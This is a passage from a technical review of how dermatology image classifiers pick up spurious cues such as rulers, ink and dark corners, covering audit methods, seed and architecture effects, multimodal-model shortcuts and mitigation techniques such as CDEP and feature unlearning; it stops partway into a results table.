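| Images with a ruler | 72 | 18 |

Rulers appear in 72% of high-scoring images and 18% of low-scoring ones, so a probe can predict rulers quite well from the score even though the classifier ignores them. The association disappears among melanomas alone, where 90% of both high-scoring and low-scoring images contain a ruler.

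#### ICON decomposition

Rane and colleagues designed ICON to avoid this mistake by considering all the labelled features and the diagnosis together. ICON measures how much a layer's numbers vary between images and divides that variation among the features and the diagnosis. It first finds combinations of features that vary together with combinations of the layer's numbers. When several features could explain the same variation, it assigns the shared part to the strongest contributor. Variation that no feature can explain goes into a separate share.

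To test ICON, the researchers first excluded 795 ISIC 2019 images that already contained a microscope-lens artifact. They then trained ten VGG-16 models, inserting the artifact into none of the melanoma images for the first model, 10% for the second, and so on up to 90%. Because of the exclusion, the first model had never seen the artifact.

Across the ten models, the share of variation in the final output that ICON assigned to the artifact rose from about 0% to 43%. This is a share of the variation that ICON could assign to nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, not the percentage of cases that the artifact decided. The inserted artifacts raised balanced accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points for the model trained with them in 10% of melanomas, and by 7.0 points for the model trained with them in 90%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily overlook even the larger effect.

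The older methods performed poorly on the model trained without the artifact. When the researchers made the artifact more common among the melanomas in the audit images, the linear probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1%. They then tested for a timestamp that was in none of the training images but often appeared alongside the microscope artifact in the audit images. ICON again assigned it less than 1%, while one type of CAV assigned it about 9% and the other between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the audit set.

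ICON also showed that both the clean model and a model trained with the artifact encoded the artifact in their early layers, as expected, since it was visible in the images. Only the model that had learned the shortcut still encoded it in its final layers.

#### What ICON needs and what it can miss

ICON needs access to the network's internals and a few hundred images with labels for every feature of interest. The planted artifacts had perfect labels, but labels for real artifacts can be badly incomplete, as they are for rulers in ISIC 2019.

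The method can also miss features that a layer encodes in complicated, nonlinear ways. It credits shared variation to the strongest contributor, so variation that a weak shortcut shares with the diagnosis it predicts could be credited to the diagnosis instead. This rule reduces false positives but may leave some real shortcuts undetected.

An unlabelled artifact can appear only as part of the unexplained share, which doesn't identify it. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with targeted tests, because it analyses existing images without changing them.

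### Comparing maps across a whole dataset

A different approach keeps the attribution maps but replaces inspection by eye with statistics. OSCAR, by Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, compares the maps of three models. To test for reliance on dark corners, for example, these would be:

- the melanoma classifier under suspicion
- a reference classifier trained on images in which dark corners are equally common in melanomas and naevi
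- a model trained to detect dark corners

OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images to produce one ranking per model. It then calculates a partial correlation to measure how closely the suspect model's ranking agrees with the artifact detector's after removing what the reference model's ranking can explain. A high value suggests that the suspect model gives unusual weight to the regions that reveal the artifact.

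The researchers tested this on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, but not on skin images. In the X-ray experiment, the irrelevant feature was the patient's sex. Nearly all the training images with fluid around the lungs came from women, and nearly all those without it from men. The partial correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 and 0.8 for Inception v3. It fell towards zero as the researchers made the training images more balanced.

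They also found that a probe could predict sex almost equally well from the biased ResNet-50 (an AUC of 92%) and the balanced one (91%). This supports Rane and colleagues' argument that finding a feature inside a network doesn't show that the network relies on it.

As a further check, Achara and colleagues used OSCAR's results to change how much each region contributed to the model's output. In the face experiment, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on its worst-performing group from 21% to 75%. With randomly shifted maps, accuracy averaged 21%, so the improvement depended on the locations. The same adjustment barely helped with chest X-rays, where the clues to a patient's sex may be spread across the whole image.

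#### Would it work on skin?

OSCAR assumes that the same region shows roughly the same thing in every image. This assumption is reasonable for a centred face or chest, and might be for dark corners. Hair, ink and rulers can appear almost anywhere, so their effects would probably disappear in the median.

The method also needs artifact labels and enough images to train a balanced reference model. Any faults in the maps, which were usually Grad-CAM maps in these experiments, carry over to its results. Grad-CAM's grid is so coarse that neighbouring regions tend to have similar ranks, but the significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent. This probably makes the correlations look more certain than they are.

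Even a reliable correlation would show only that two models highlight similar places. Proving that a classifier depends on an artifact would still require changing the artifact and showing that the diagnosis changes as a result.

### Testing features that can't be cut out

A colour tint or an uneven pigment network has no outline, so researchers can't cut it out and paste it into another image. They can instead use an image generator to make pictures that differ mainly in that feature. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit in which DeGrave and colleagues combined generated images with dermatologists' judgement to examine five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers used pigmentation patterns in the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the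 colour balance.

The same approach can test general-purpose models. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) first flags features likely to affect a model's malignancy score. It then adds coloured dots, or a scalp or face background, to generated skin images and compares the scores before and after. The dots imitate the marks dermatologists make before a biopsy.

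A generator may change more than one feature. Rahman and colleagues built one with a separate setting for each of seven dermoscopic structures. According to a separate detector, turning up the pigmentation setting increased pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the blue-white haze by 7.2. If a classifier's melanoma score then rises, the haze could be the cause.

#### The audit needs controls too

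Rahman and colleagues therefore tested their audit on classifiers for which they thought they knew what it should find. They trained one to detect the blue-white haze, but the audit failed to identify haze as the classifier's main feature. The problem was largely with the control. Haze was so rare in the training images that the "high haze" and "low haze" groups differed more in blood vessels than in haze, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels.

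They then trained 16 new classifiers for four structures, using pairs of images that were closely matched on the other six. The audit identified the right structure for all 16, compared with 11 for their version of TCAV. The researchers added these controls after the first audit had failed, but set the new pass mark before running them.

They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so there was no real link between image and diagnosis to learn. Some of these classifiers still showed statistically significant responses to the generator's settings. Significance alone is therefore weak evidence of reliance, and the size of the response matters more. The melanoma classifiers responded to the pigmentation setting about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled diagnoses, after adjusting for differences in the spread of their scores.

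Before trusting a test for reliance on rulers, it makes sense to try it on one classifier that certainly relies on them and another that could not have learned to. Rane and colleagues obtained both kinds of classifier for a microscope artifact by planting it themselves.

### From a suspicious map to a test

Somebody has to suspect an artifact before they can remove it. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that methods such as TCAV can test only concepts the user has already named, while inspecting thousands of individual maps is laborious and depends on what the inspector notices. They extend Spectral Relevance Analysis, which automatically groups similar attribution maps so that a person can look for what each group has in common, such as a patch near the edge of the image. They apply it to ISIC 2019 and other collections.

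Grouping can reveal a suspect that nobody had named, but a person still has to recognise it and decide whether it is medically irrelevant. It also depends on the maps highlighting the artifact in the first place. A practical procedure would be:

1. Make maps for many images, including ones the classifier got wrong, and look for highlighted artifacts that recur. Also list artifacts that are more common with one diagnosis, in case the maps miss them.
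2. Choose one artifact and edit it in both directions. Remove it where it occurs naturally, and add it to lesions of the opposite diagnosis without covering them. Wegley and colleagues' masks for hair, rulers, ink and dark corners could save much of the work on ISIC 2019 images.
3. Repeat the same kind of edit on plain skin. For an inserted object, also repaint the area it covered, as Nauta and colleagues did.
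4. Count how many diagnoses change in each direction at the clinic's cut-off, and compare this with the control edits. Try several sizes and designs of the artifact.
5. To find out whether the classifier learned the association in training, run the same test on a model trained without it.

If step 4 shows a clear effect, the classifier's diagnoses depend on the artifact in those images, even if its maps don't highlight the artifact. If step 4 shows no effect, that rules out dependence only on the versions of the artifact tested.

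## Why do equally accurate models use different features, and is architecture the cause?

Training images often don't determine which features a network should use, so the choice depends partly on chance events during training. All 30 of Young and colleagues' equally accurate models shared one architecture, so chance and differences in the training images and settings are enough to explain why their maps differed. Architecture may well have its own effect, but comparisons of skin classifiers so far don't cleanly separate it from the effects of other differences between models.

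### Many solutions with the same score

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which developers set aside for testing from the same source as the training data. The pipeline includes the images, architecture, settings and training procedure. The resulting models can behave very differently in use, although developers often treat them as interchangeable because their test scores match.

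Shortcut learning explains why a model fails when the images change, but two models from the same pipeline can also fail in different ways because of underspecification. Testing one model for reliance on rulers is therefore weak evidence about whether another relies on them.

D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the computer's random choices during training. In one experiment with classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy on a given skin type varied between the copies. Retraining a classifier could therefore change how well it works for patients with dark skin without much change in its overall accuracy.

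Some of this variation may be noise, at least for skin types with few test photographs. Suppose two copies are tested on 200 photographs of one skin type, and on 30 of them one copy is right and the other wrong. Even if the copies are equally good, their accuracy could easily differ by 3 percentage points by chance. The experiment also measured accuracy rather than feature use, so it doesn't show which features the copies relied on.

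### How a starting point can decide the diagnosis

A very small classifier shows how the seed can matter. It has two inputs: $x_L$ is 1 if the lesion looks suspicious and −1 if it doesn't, and $x_C$ is 1 if the image has dark corners and −1 if it doesn't. Its logit is:

$$z = w_L x_L + w_C x_C$$

Suppose every melanoma in the training images looks suspicious and has dark corners, and no naevus has either feature. The two inputs are then always equal, so the logit depends only on the sum of the weights. Any two weights that add up to 4 give every melanoma a probability of 98% and every naevus a probability of 2%.

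Training moves each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss. Because the inputs are always equal, the two slopes are equal too, and each step changes both weights by the same amount. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value:

| | Starting weights (lesion, corners) | Trained weights (lesion, corners) | Melanoma with dark corners | Melanoma without dark corners |
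|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Copy 2 | −1, 1 | 1, 3 | 98% | 12% |

The two copies differ only in their initial weights. Both have an AUC of 100% on images like those in the training set, but they give opposite diagnoses for a melanoma without dark corners.

Real networks have millions of weights, and no artifact matches the diagnosis perfectly. A pretrained network starts from the same filters each time, but its new final layers start from random weights. The image order and the outputs that dropout switches off are also random. Where a spurious cue and a medical sign indicate the same diagnosis, training does little to favor one over the other.

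#### The training images and settings matter too

Images in which the cues disagree can teach a model which cue to rely on, but a random subset may not contain any. Suppose only 10 of the 5,203 naevi that Young and colleagues had available for training showed dark corners. A random subset of 818 naevi would miss all ten about 18% of the time, so two or three of their 15 subsets would contain no example of a harmless mole with dark corners.

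Training settings can also favour one solution. Weight decay, a common setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the small classifier, it would gradually remove the difference between the two weights. Both copies would then give the melanoma without dark corners the same probability, 50%, which wouldn't help a doctor much.

### How architecture could matter

An architecture effect would shift every copy toward the same feature, regardless of its seed. Suppose one design produces a corner signal twice as strong, so that $x_C$ is 2 or −2, and both weights start at 0. The slope for the corner weight is always twice the slope for the lesion weight, so the corner weight grows twice as fast. It also multiplies a stronger signal. When the logit for a typical melanoma reaches 4, the corners contribute 3.2 and the lesion 0.8. A melanoma without dark corners gets a probability of 8%,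 so every copy with this design and starting point would miss it.

One way a real architecture might strengthen one signal relative to another is through its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect a single position in a feature map. A network with a small receptive field has to combine evidence from local patches, which may suit hairs and pigment lines. A large receptive field lets one filter respond to the outline of a whole lesion or to the dark ring around the picture.

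The pooling method determines how much an artifact's size counts. Suppose a ruler filter has a response of 10 at one of 64 positions, and a corner filter has the same response at 16 positions. Average pooling gives 0.16 for the ruler and 2.5 for the corners, while max pooling gives 10 for both. Average pooling should therefore make large artifacts easier to learn than small ones, although training can compensate with a larger weight for the ruler.

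In a transformer, attention lets each patch take in information from any other patch, even in the first layer. A CNN usually needs many layers to connect a lesion with a ruler at the edge of the picture. This difference doesn't clearly make either design more prone to shortcuts. It might make it easier for a transformer to link the ruler with melanoma, but also to use the ruler as a scale to measure the lesion, which is medically useful.

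Pretraining often changes along with the architecture. ResNet-50 classifiers are usually pretrained on ImageNet photographs with category labels, while the image network in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, learned from captions. If a ResNet-50 and a CLIP network use different features in skin images, the cause could be pretraining rather than architecture.

### How a study of one architecture became evidence about many

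Some of the literature supports the idea that architecture explains the differences, but one often-repeated version of this claim rests on a mistake. In *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan (2020) describe the 30 melanoma classifiers and conclude that "distinct neural network architectures tend to learn different features". However, all 30 were versions of Inception, and the review's table of studies lists the model as Inception.

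The reviewers may have meant "networks" when they wrote "architectures", but the difference matters in practice because they suggest that researchers can adjust the architecture and training settings when maps reveal spurious features. Suppose half of all trained models rely on dark corners, whatever their architecture. A developer who finds the fault and switches to a new architecture then has a 50% chance of getting a model without it, and would naturally credit the new architecture, even though retraining the old one would have worked just as often.

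The same review describes a study in which two CNN architectures, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, seemed to learn similar features when classifying masses on breast X-rays. Saliency maps suggested that both had learned the edges of the mass, the main clinical criterion, and were also sensitive to the surrounding tissue. This is fairly weak evidence, because gradient-based maps can trace edges regardless of what a network has learned.

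### What would show an architecture effect?

A convincing test would need several retrained copies of each architecture, because a single copy of each can't separate the design from the seed. Suppose researchers paste a coloured patch into melanoma images and measure how many percentage points of sensitivity each copy loses:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
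| Architecture A | 5 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 30 |
| Architecture B | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 35 |

Someone who compared only the first copy of A with the last copy of B would find a difference of 55 points and might well recommend A. But the averages differ by only 5 points, which chance can easily explain when copies of the same design differ by up to 55. The same problem appeared in one of D'Amour and colleagues' language-model tests, where retrained copies of one architecture differed from each other more than different architectures did.

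The copies should also be about equally accurate. A weak classifier may use odd features because it has not learned the useful ones, rather than because of its architecture.

The measurement must work the same way for every architecture, but Grad-CAM doesn't. Its grid size depends on the network, so the same evidence can look compact in one map and spread out in another. The choice of layer also affects the map, as Williamson and colleagues' results for DenseNet-201 showed.

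Kernel SHAP avoids the grid if every model gets the same regions and fill-in value. But masking part of an image may affect a transformer less than a CNN, which could cause some of the difference between their maps. An intervention test is the safest choice because every model gets the same edited photograph.

### Two Inception networks and a DenseNet

Arun and colleagues made one of the few comparisons that included a retrained copy of the same model. They trained two Inception v3 networks independently to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, then compared the networks' saliency maps with each other and with those of a DenseNet121. They used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank pixels by importance.

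The two Inception networks produced considerably different maps with every method, which is consistent with Young and colleagues' finding on skin images. Maps also differed between Inception and DenseNet, least with Grad-CAM and most with SmoothGrad and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. The researchers conclude that Grad-CAM is "highly agnostic to model architecture".

That conclusion is about the map method, and it has at least two explanations. The networks may have used similar parts of the X-ray, in which case architecture made little difference. Or Grad-CAM's coarse grid may have hidden the differences, because enlarging a few dozen values to the size of the full image produces smooth maps that tend to correlate. The noisier methods could exaggerate differences, since two maps can highlight the same lung and still rank its individual pixels very differently.

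The choice of explanation method can also change how much retrained copies seem to differ. Singh and colleagues describe a brain-scan study in which researchers trained the same network several times and compared its average maps. The differences between runs were about ten times as large with occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, as with three other methods.

Arun and colleagues compared only two Inception networks and one DenseNet, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary with more copies of each. Chest X-rays also show the same organs in roughly the same places, so their saliency maps may agree more than those of skin images would.

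### Eleven architectures on skin photographs

Jalaboi and colleagues provide much better evidence, because they trained and tested each of 11 CNN architectures five times. They gave all the networks the same initial training on a private collection of skin photographs, then fine-tuned them on 261 photographs of six skin conditions and tested them on 263 others.

They use the F1 score to measure both diagnostic performance and overlap with dermatologists' markings. For diagnosis, F1 is high only if a network finds most cases of a condition and is usually right when it predicts that condition. The diagnostic figures below are simple averages over the six conditions. The last two columns show how much of the marked area the maps covered (sensitivity) and how much of the unmarked area they left out (specificity).

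| Architecture | Diagnosis, F1 | Overlap, F1 | Overlap, sensitivity | Overlap, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Xception | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Inception v3 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| VGG-16 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
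| MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| NASNetMobile | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Diagnostic performance correlated only weakly with overlap (about 0.16 across the 11 architectures). NASNetMobile had the second-highest overlap but was one of the two worst at diagnosis, so a network can highlight the right area and still diagnose poorly.

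ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 are the most useful pair for judging whether architecture is the cause. Both had a diagnostic score of 0.65, but their overlap scores were 0.35 and 0.39, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 across five runs. Inception v3 and ResNet50V2 also had similar diagnostic scores, and their overlap scores differed by 0.05. These differences are several times larger than the variation between runs, so that variation can't explain them.

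#### Did the networks differ, or only their maps?

It is less clear that these networks used different features. The overlap score counts partial brightness, so it depends on how widely a map spreads as well as where it peaks. Suppose dermatologists mark 20 squares of a 100-square grid. A map with full brightness in 8 of those squares and none elsewhere has an F1 of 0.57. A second map has the same 8 bright squares, half brightness in the other 12 marked squares, and quarter brightness in 20 unmarked squares. Its F1 is 0.72, although both maps peak in the same place.

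The table shows this pattern, with ResNet50V2's maps covering less of the marked area than Inception v3's but also spilling less outside it. The researchers describe the same contrast in their example pictures, where maps from older designs such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50 highlighted a single typical lesion and maps from newer ones highlighted the whole affected area. The older networks may have relied on one lesion, or their maps may just have been more compact. Grid size alone can't explain every difference, since ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0 normally both have a 7 × 7 grid, but other parts of a network can also affect how far a map spreads.

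The coarse grid probably explains another of the study's results. Most of the networks' maps covered small features, such as the blocked pores of acne, more completely than the average dermatologist's markings did, while many did worse on large areas of scale or sun damage. One bright square of the grid can cover a whole blocked pore even if the network hasn't identified it precisely.

The researchers also tuned the training settings separately for each architecture, so part of the difference could come from those settings. If the five runs repeated only the final fine-tuning, they would understate how much fully retrained copies differ.

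#### Which networks highlighted the watermark?

The four networks whose maps highlighted the watermark on the vitiligo photograph were EfficientNet-B0, MobileNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG-16. Their designs have little in common. VGG-16 is old and very large, while the other three are newer and small.

This is only one photograph, so it doesn't show that these architectures are more likely than others to use watermarks. The study could have tested this by removing the watermarks from its test photographs and rerunning all 55 trained networks, then measuring how often each architecture's diagnosis changed and whether its five copies agreed.

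Even a clear result would not transfer directly to melanoma. Acne and psoriasis often produce many lesions across a photograph, so a network can use one lesion or all of them, but a dermoscopy image normally shows a single mole.

### Five classifiers from different developers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, studied five classifiers using altered photographs instead of saliency maps. The classifiers, which included two free phone apps and a retrained entry from an ISIC competition, had to distinguish melanomas from lesions that look like them. For each classifier, an image generator altered photographs until the classifier's output changed, while keeping the rest of the picture as similar as possible. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences.

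For example, if the version with the higher melanoma score has darker pigment and pinker surrounding skin, the classifier may use either or both of these features. Unlike an attribution map, the method can reveal changes across the whole picture, such as in colour balance, which these classifiers used.

The audit shows that classifiers from more than one research group use undesirable features. It can't show which differences between the classifiers come from architecture, because the developers also used different training images and methods, and the audit covered only one trained version of each classifier. And since each generator learns from the classifier it explains, two generators might emphasise different changes even if their classifiers used the same features.

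### CNNs and transformers

CNNs differ from transformers in design much more than they differ from each other, so an architecture effect should be easier to find by comparing a CNN with a transformer. Recent studies report different maps for the two, but they base this on a few example images.

Pritam, O and Jain (2025), in *SkinGenBench*, trained five networks on dermoscopy images, with computer-generated melanomas added to the real ones. ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16 performed almost equally well, with melanoma AUCs of 97.9% and 98.0%. Both figures may be too high, because the test set seems to have included about 300 generated melanomas. The reported sensitivities are exact fractions of 613 melanomas, compared with 313 in the version without generated images. In that version, the two networks' AUCs were also nearly equal, at 96.4% and 96.3%.

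According to the researchers, ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps were compact and followed the lesion, while the transformer's spread beyond it. The transformer may have used the surrounding skin more, but Grad-CAM might also produce a scattered map for a transformer even if both networks relied only on the lesion. This is because the transformer normally has a 14 × 14 grid of patches, compared with ResNet-50's 7 × 7, and each patch may carry information from elsewhere in the image. The comparison is based on one figure, with no measurement of how much of each map lay outside the lesion.

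In *Explainable depth-wise and channel-wise fusion models for multi-class skin lesion classification*, AbuAlkebash, Saleh and Ertunç (2026) conclude that the way a classifier combines its networks "directly dictates" how clinically interpretable it is. They built six classifiers, FM1 to FM6, that combine two CNNs in different ways, and added a transformer to four of them. In their example pictures, the Grad-CAM and SHAP maps of FM5 and FM6 followed irregular borders and uneven colours, while those of FM3 and FM4 were fragmented and often highlighted the background.

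FM3 was still one of the best classifiers. It classified 1,813 of the 2,005 test images correctly, compared with 1,816 for FM6 and 1,810 for FM5, and it had the highest F1 score for melanoma. Either FM3 did just as well with less sensible features, or the maps misrepresented the features it used. The study doesn't show which, because it reports no variation across retrained copies and no intervention tests. FM5 and FM6 also combine their features on grids of different sizes, which could by itself change how tidy their maps look.

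FM6 had the clearest maps, but one of its mistakes looks very much like a shortcut. It classified a naevus as melanoma, and both its Grad-CAM and SHAP maps highlighted air bubbles in the fluid between the skin and the lens. The agreement between the two methods is a good reason to suspect the bubbles, and repainting them would be an easy test. Even if the bubbles did cause the error, one case wouldn't show whether FM6 is more or less sensitive to them than the other five designs.

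#### A better starting point for a fair test

In *CNNs, Transformers, Hybrid, and Vision Language Models for Skin Cancer Detection*, Dey, Yan and Hajjdiab (2026) compared twelve networks under more uniform conditions. They used the same training, validation and test patients for every network, and most of the networks also had the same final layers. The images came from Brazilian primary care, and the researchers did not crop them or remove artifacts.

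The AUCs ranged from 87.7% for Inception v3 to 93.0% for SigLIP, a network that learned from images and text. All four CNNs scored lower than the other eight networks. But the test set had only about 345 images, so an AUC of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 3 points. The researchers also used only one random seed, and some of the ranking could change if they trained the networks again with a different one.

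In the study, three transformers and CLIP's image network had AUCs between 91.4% and 91.6%. The study doesn't show which features these networks used, because it included no maps or artifact tests. The researchers have published their code, so someone could train several copies of each network, add the same rulers or ink to the same photographs, and count how many diagnoses change. Including DenseNet121, the best CNN at 90.3%, would extend the comparison to another architecture family at nearly the same accuracy.

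### Do large multimodal models use the same shortcuts?

Large multimodal models, which take text and images as input and produce text, can use some of the same irrelevant features. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* tested two versions of OpenFlamingo, an openly available model, on distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions.

To find shortcuts that nobody had suspected, the researchers tested thousands of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words. A separate model estimated how well each word described each photograph. The researchers then found the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal numbers that corresponded to each word, and calculated how a small step in that direction would change the probability of the answer "malignant".

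In initial tests on models trained to rely on simple coloured shapes, the method identified the direction of a spurious feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based only on correlations between images and answers. It did not work for a shape's position in the image, which is the kind of feature attribution maps are most useful for.

On skin photographs, two of the concepts that raised the malignancy score were "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple discolouration caused by bleeding under the skin. The photographs that best matched these concepts showed blue and purple surgical ink. Although the words were wrong, the researchers still used them to find an artifact they could test.

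#### The prompt can change the shortcut

The researchers drew blue and purple dots on generated pictures of plain skin. When the prompt contained only the question, the dots raised the smaller model's malignancy score on both light and dark skin. Adding example cases with their diagnoses to the prompt removed this effect on light skin but not on dark skin.

The model's architecture and weights were the same in both tests, so the examples in the prompt must have changed how much it relied on ink. An ordinary melanoma CNN doesn't have this source of variation, because it receives only the photograph. For a multimodal model, a test for shortcuts applies only to the prompt that the researchers used, so a hospital that rewrote its prompt would need to test again.

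The dots were on plain skin, however, so the model may have classified the dots as suspicious lesions. To show that ink changes a diagnosis, the researchers would need to add ink beside real lesions, as in the tests of commercial CNNs, and compare its effect with that of dots in other colours.

The larger model gave lower malignancy scores to pictures of faces and scalps than to pictures of plain skin. This is harder to call a shortcut, since doctors also consider where on the body a lesion is, but it could still cause missed cancers if the model lowers the score too much. The pictures of faces and plain skin were generated separately, so differences in lighting or other details may also have affected the scores.

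OpenFlamingo is much weaker than the leading multimodal models of 2026, so these results may not apply to them. The researchers chose the smaller version because it reproduced a pattern that an earlier study found in GPT-4o, where adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy on dark skin and reduced it on light skin. That similarity doesn't establish that GPT-4o uses ink. The concept method can't test whether it does, because it needs access to a model's internal numbers, but adding ink to photographs and comparing the answers would work on any commercial model.

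## Can a classifier be made to ignore irrelevant features?

Only partly, so far. Researchers have made classifiers less sensitive to coloured patches, ink and rulers, but these artifacts still change some diagnoses afterwards.

The simplest remedy is to leave out every training image that contains the artifact. But Anders and colleagues point out that this also discards useful information about the lesions, which matters most when there are few images. Nauta and colleagues' retraining experiment also showed that a classifier trained only on images without patches can still misclassify an image that has one.

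Other remedies change the training loss, the network's internal features, the training images or the finished network:

| What the remedy changes | How it works | What people must supply | Role of attribution maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Adds a penalty when an artifact contributes to the output | Outlines of the artifacts or lesions | Attribution scores form the penalty |
| Internal features | Makes the artifact hard to detect from them | A label for each image that has the artifact | None |
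| Training images | Repaints backgrounds or removes images | Little or nothing, depending on the method | Choose the area to repaint, or none |
| Finished network | Edits the weights of selected layers | A few images with the artifact removed by hand | Choose which layer to edit |

### Penalties during training

Ordinary training rewards a correct diagnosis however the network reaches it. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a penalty for using coloured patches. In simplified form, their loss is:

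$$L = L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum |\beta_{\text{patch}}|$$

Here $\beta_{\text{patch}}$ is the patch's contribution to the output, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a network can reach a diagnosis loss of 0.10 on an image by using the patch, which contributes 0.4, or a loss of 0.15 by using only the lesion. Ordinary training favours using the patch because the loss is lower. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty raises the total loss to 0.50 when the network uses the patch, so training favours the lesion-only option, whose total stays at 0.15.

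The method is called contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition splits the numbers in every layer into a part that comes from the patch ($\beta$) and a remainder ($\gamma$). In the final layer, the two parts add up to the logit. Computing this split takes a single forward pass. Penalising gradients requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which is slower and needs much more memory.

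Rieger and colleagues tested CDEP on 21,654 ISIC images. About half of the benign images had patches and none of the malignant ones did. They found the patches automatically, by dividing each photograph into regions and selecting those whose colour differed substantially from typical white skin. That rule might mistake dark skin for a patch, so it would need changing for a more varied collection. They then trained the final layers of a pretrained VGG-16:

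| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | F1, test images without patches | AUC, all test images | F1, all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87% | 0.56 | 93% | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 88% | 0.59 | 93% | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 75% | 0.46 | 86% | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 89% | 0.61 | 94% | 0.60 |

CDEP did best, but its AUC was only one point higher than that of a classifier trained without the patched images. The gradient penalty did badly, perhaps because memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and restricted how much they could tune its settings.

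An independent comparison, *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), found no benefit from CDEP on ISIC 2019. Accuracy on the two test sets was 92.3% and 87.9% with CDEP, compared with 93.0% and 88.4% with ordinary training. The gradient penalty did slightly better than CDEP, at 94.2% and 88.1%. But on handwritten digits with a planted cue, CDEP raised accuracy from 78.9% to 97.1%, and the gradient penalty raised it to 98.8%.

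The ISIC tests may understate how well the penalties work. For example, Rieger and colleagues' test images included no cancers with a patch. Nauta and colleagues created such images by pasting patches into images of cancers.

#### Penalising everything outside the lesion

In *GradMask*, Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) penalise gradients everywhere outside the lesion, so nobody has to identify the artifacts. They tested this on medical scans, with only 64 or 128 training images per task. Averaged over 20 runs, the AUC rose from 80.9% to 83.6% for liver scans, from 77.6% to 78.3% for the pancreas and from 86.4% to 87.7% for the heart, but fell from 82.6% to 79.8% for brain tumours.

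For skin images, this method would require an outline of every lesion. It would discourage the classifier from using rulers and dark corners, but also from using sun damage around an actinic keratosis. It would not stop the classifier from using hair that crosses the lesion.

### Removing the artifact from the internal features

Another approach is to make the network's features useless for detecting an artifact such as a ruler. If later layers can't detect the ruler from those features, the diagnosis can't depend on it. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022) tested two ways of doing this, neither of which uses attribution maps.

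Both attach a second output, an artifact detector, to the features that the network uses for its diagnosis. In gradient reversal, the detector learns to recognise rulers as usual, but the feature layers receive its gradient with the sign flipped. Leaving out an extra term that the full method adds for the same purpose, each feature weight $w$ changes as follows:

$$w := w - \alpha\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{diagnosis}}}{\partial w} - \mu \frac{\partial L_{\text{artifact}}}{\partial w}\right)$$

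The minus sign inside the brackets moves the weights towards features that make the detector perform worse. The number $\mu$ sets how much this counts compared with improving the diagnosis.

The other method, confusion loss, trains the features to leave the detector undecided. If the detector gives probability $p_i$ to each of $n$ answers, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

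For "ruler" and "no ruler", this loss is 2.31 when the detector assigns 99% probability to either answer, and reaches its minimum of 0.69 when it assigns 50% to each. Training alternates between improving the detector and changing the features to push its probabilities toward 50%.

#### The test on ink and rulers

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used 35,574 ISIC images, but deliberately exaggerated the link between malignancy and ink or rulers. For the ink experiment, they removed every benign image that contained ink and added many altered copies of the malignant images that contained it. They prepared a separate training set for rulers in a similar way. They wanted to reproduce the false alarms that Winkler and colleagues had found in a commercial classifier, whose training data were not available.

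They then tested the classifiers on Winkler and colleagues' 130 lesions, with and without ink, and pasted rulers into the plain images for the other experiment. These are the average AUCs over six training runs:

| Method | Ink experiment, plain images | Ink experiment, images with ink | Ruler experiment, plain images | Ruler experiment, images with rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.0% | 90.2% | 99.9% | 83.1% |
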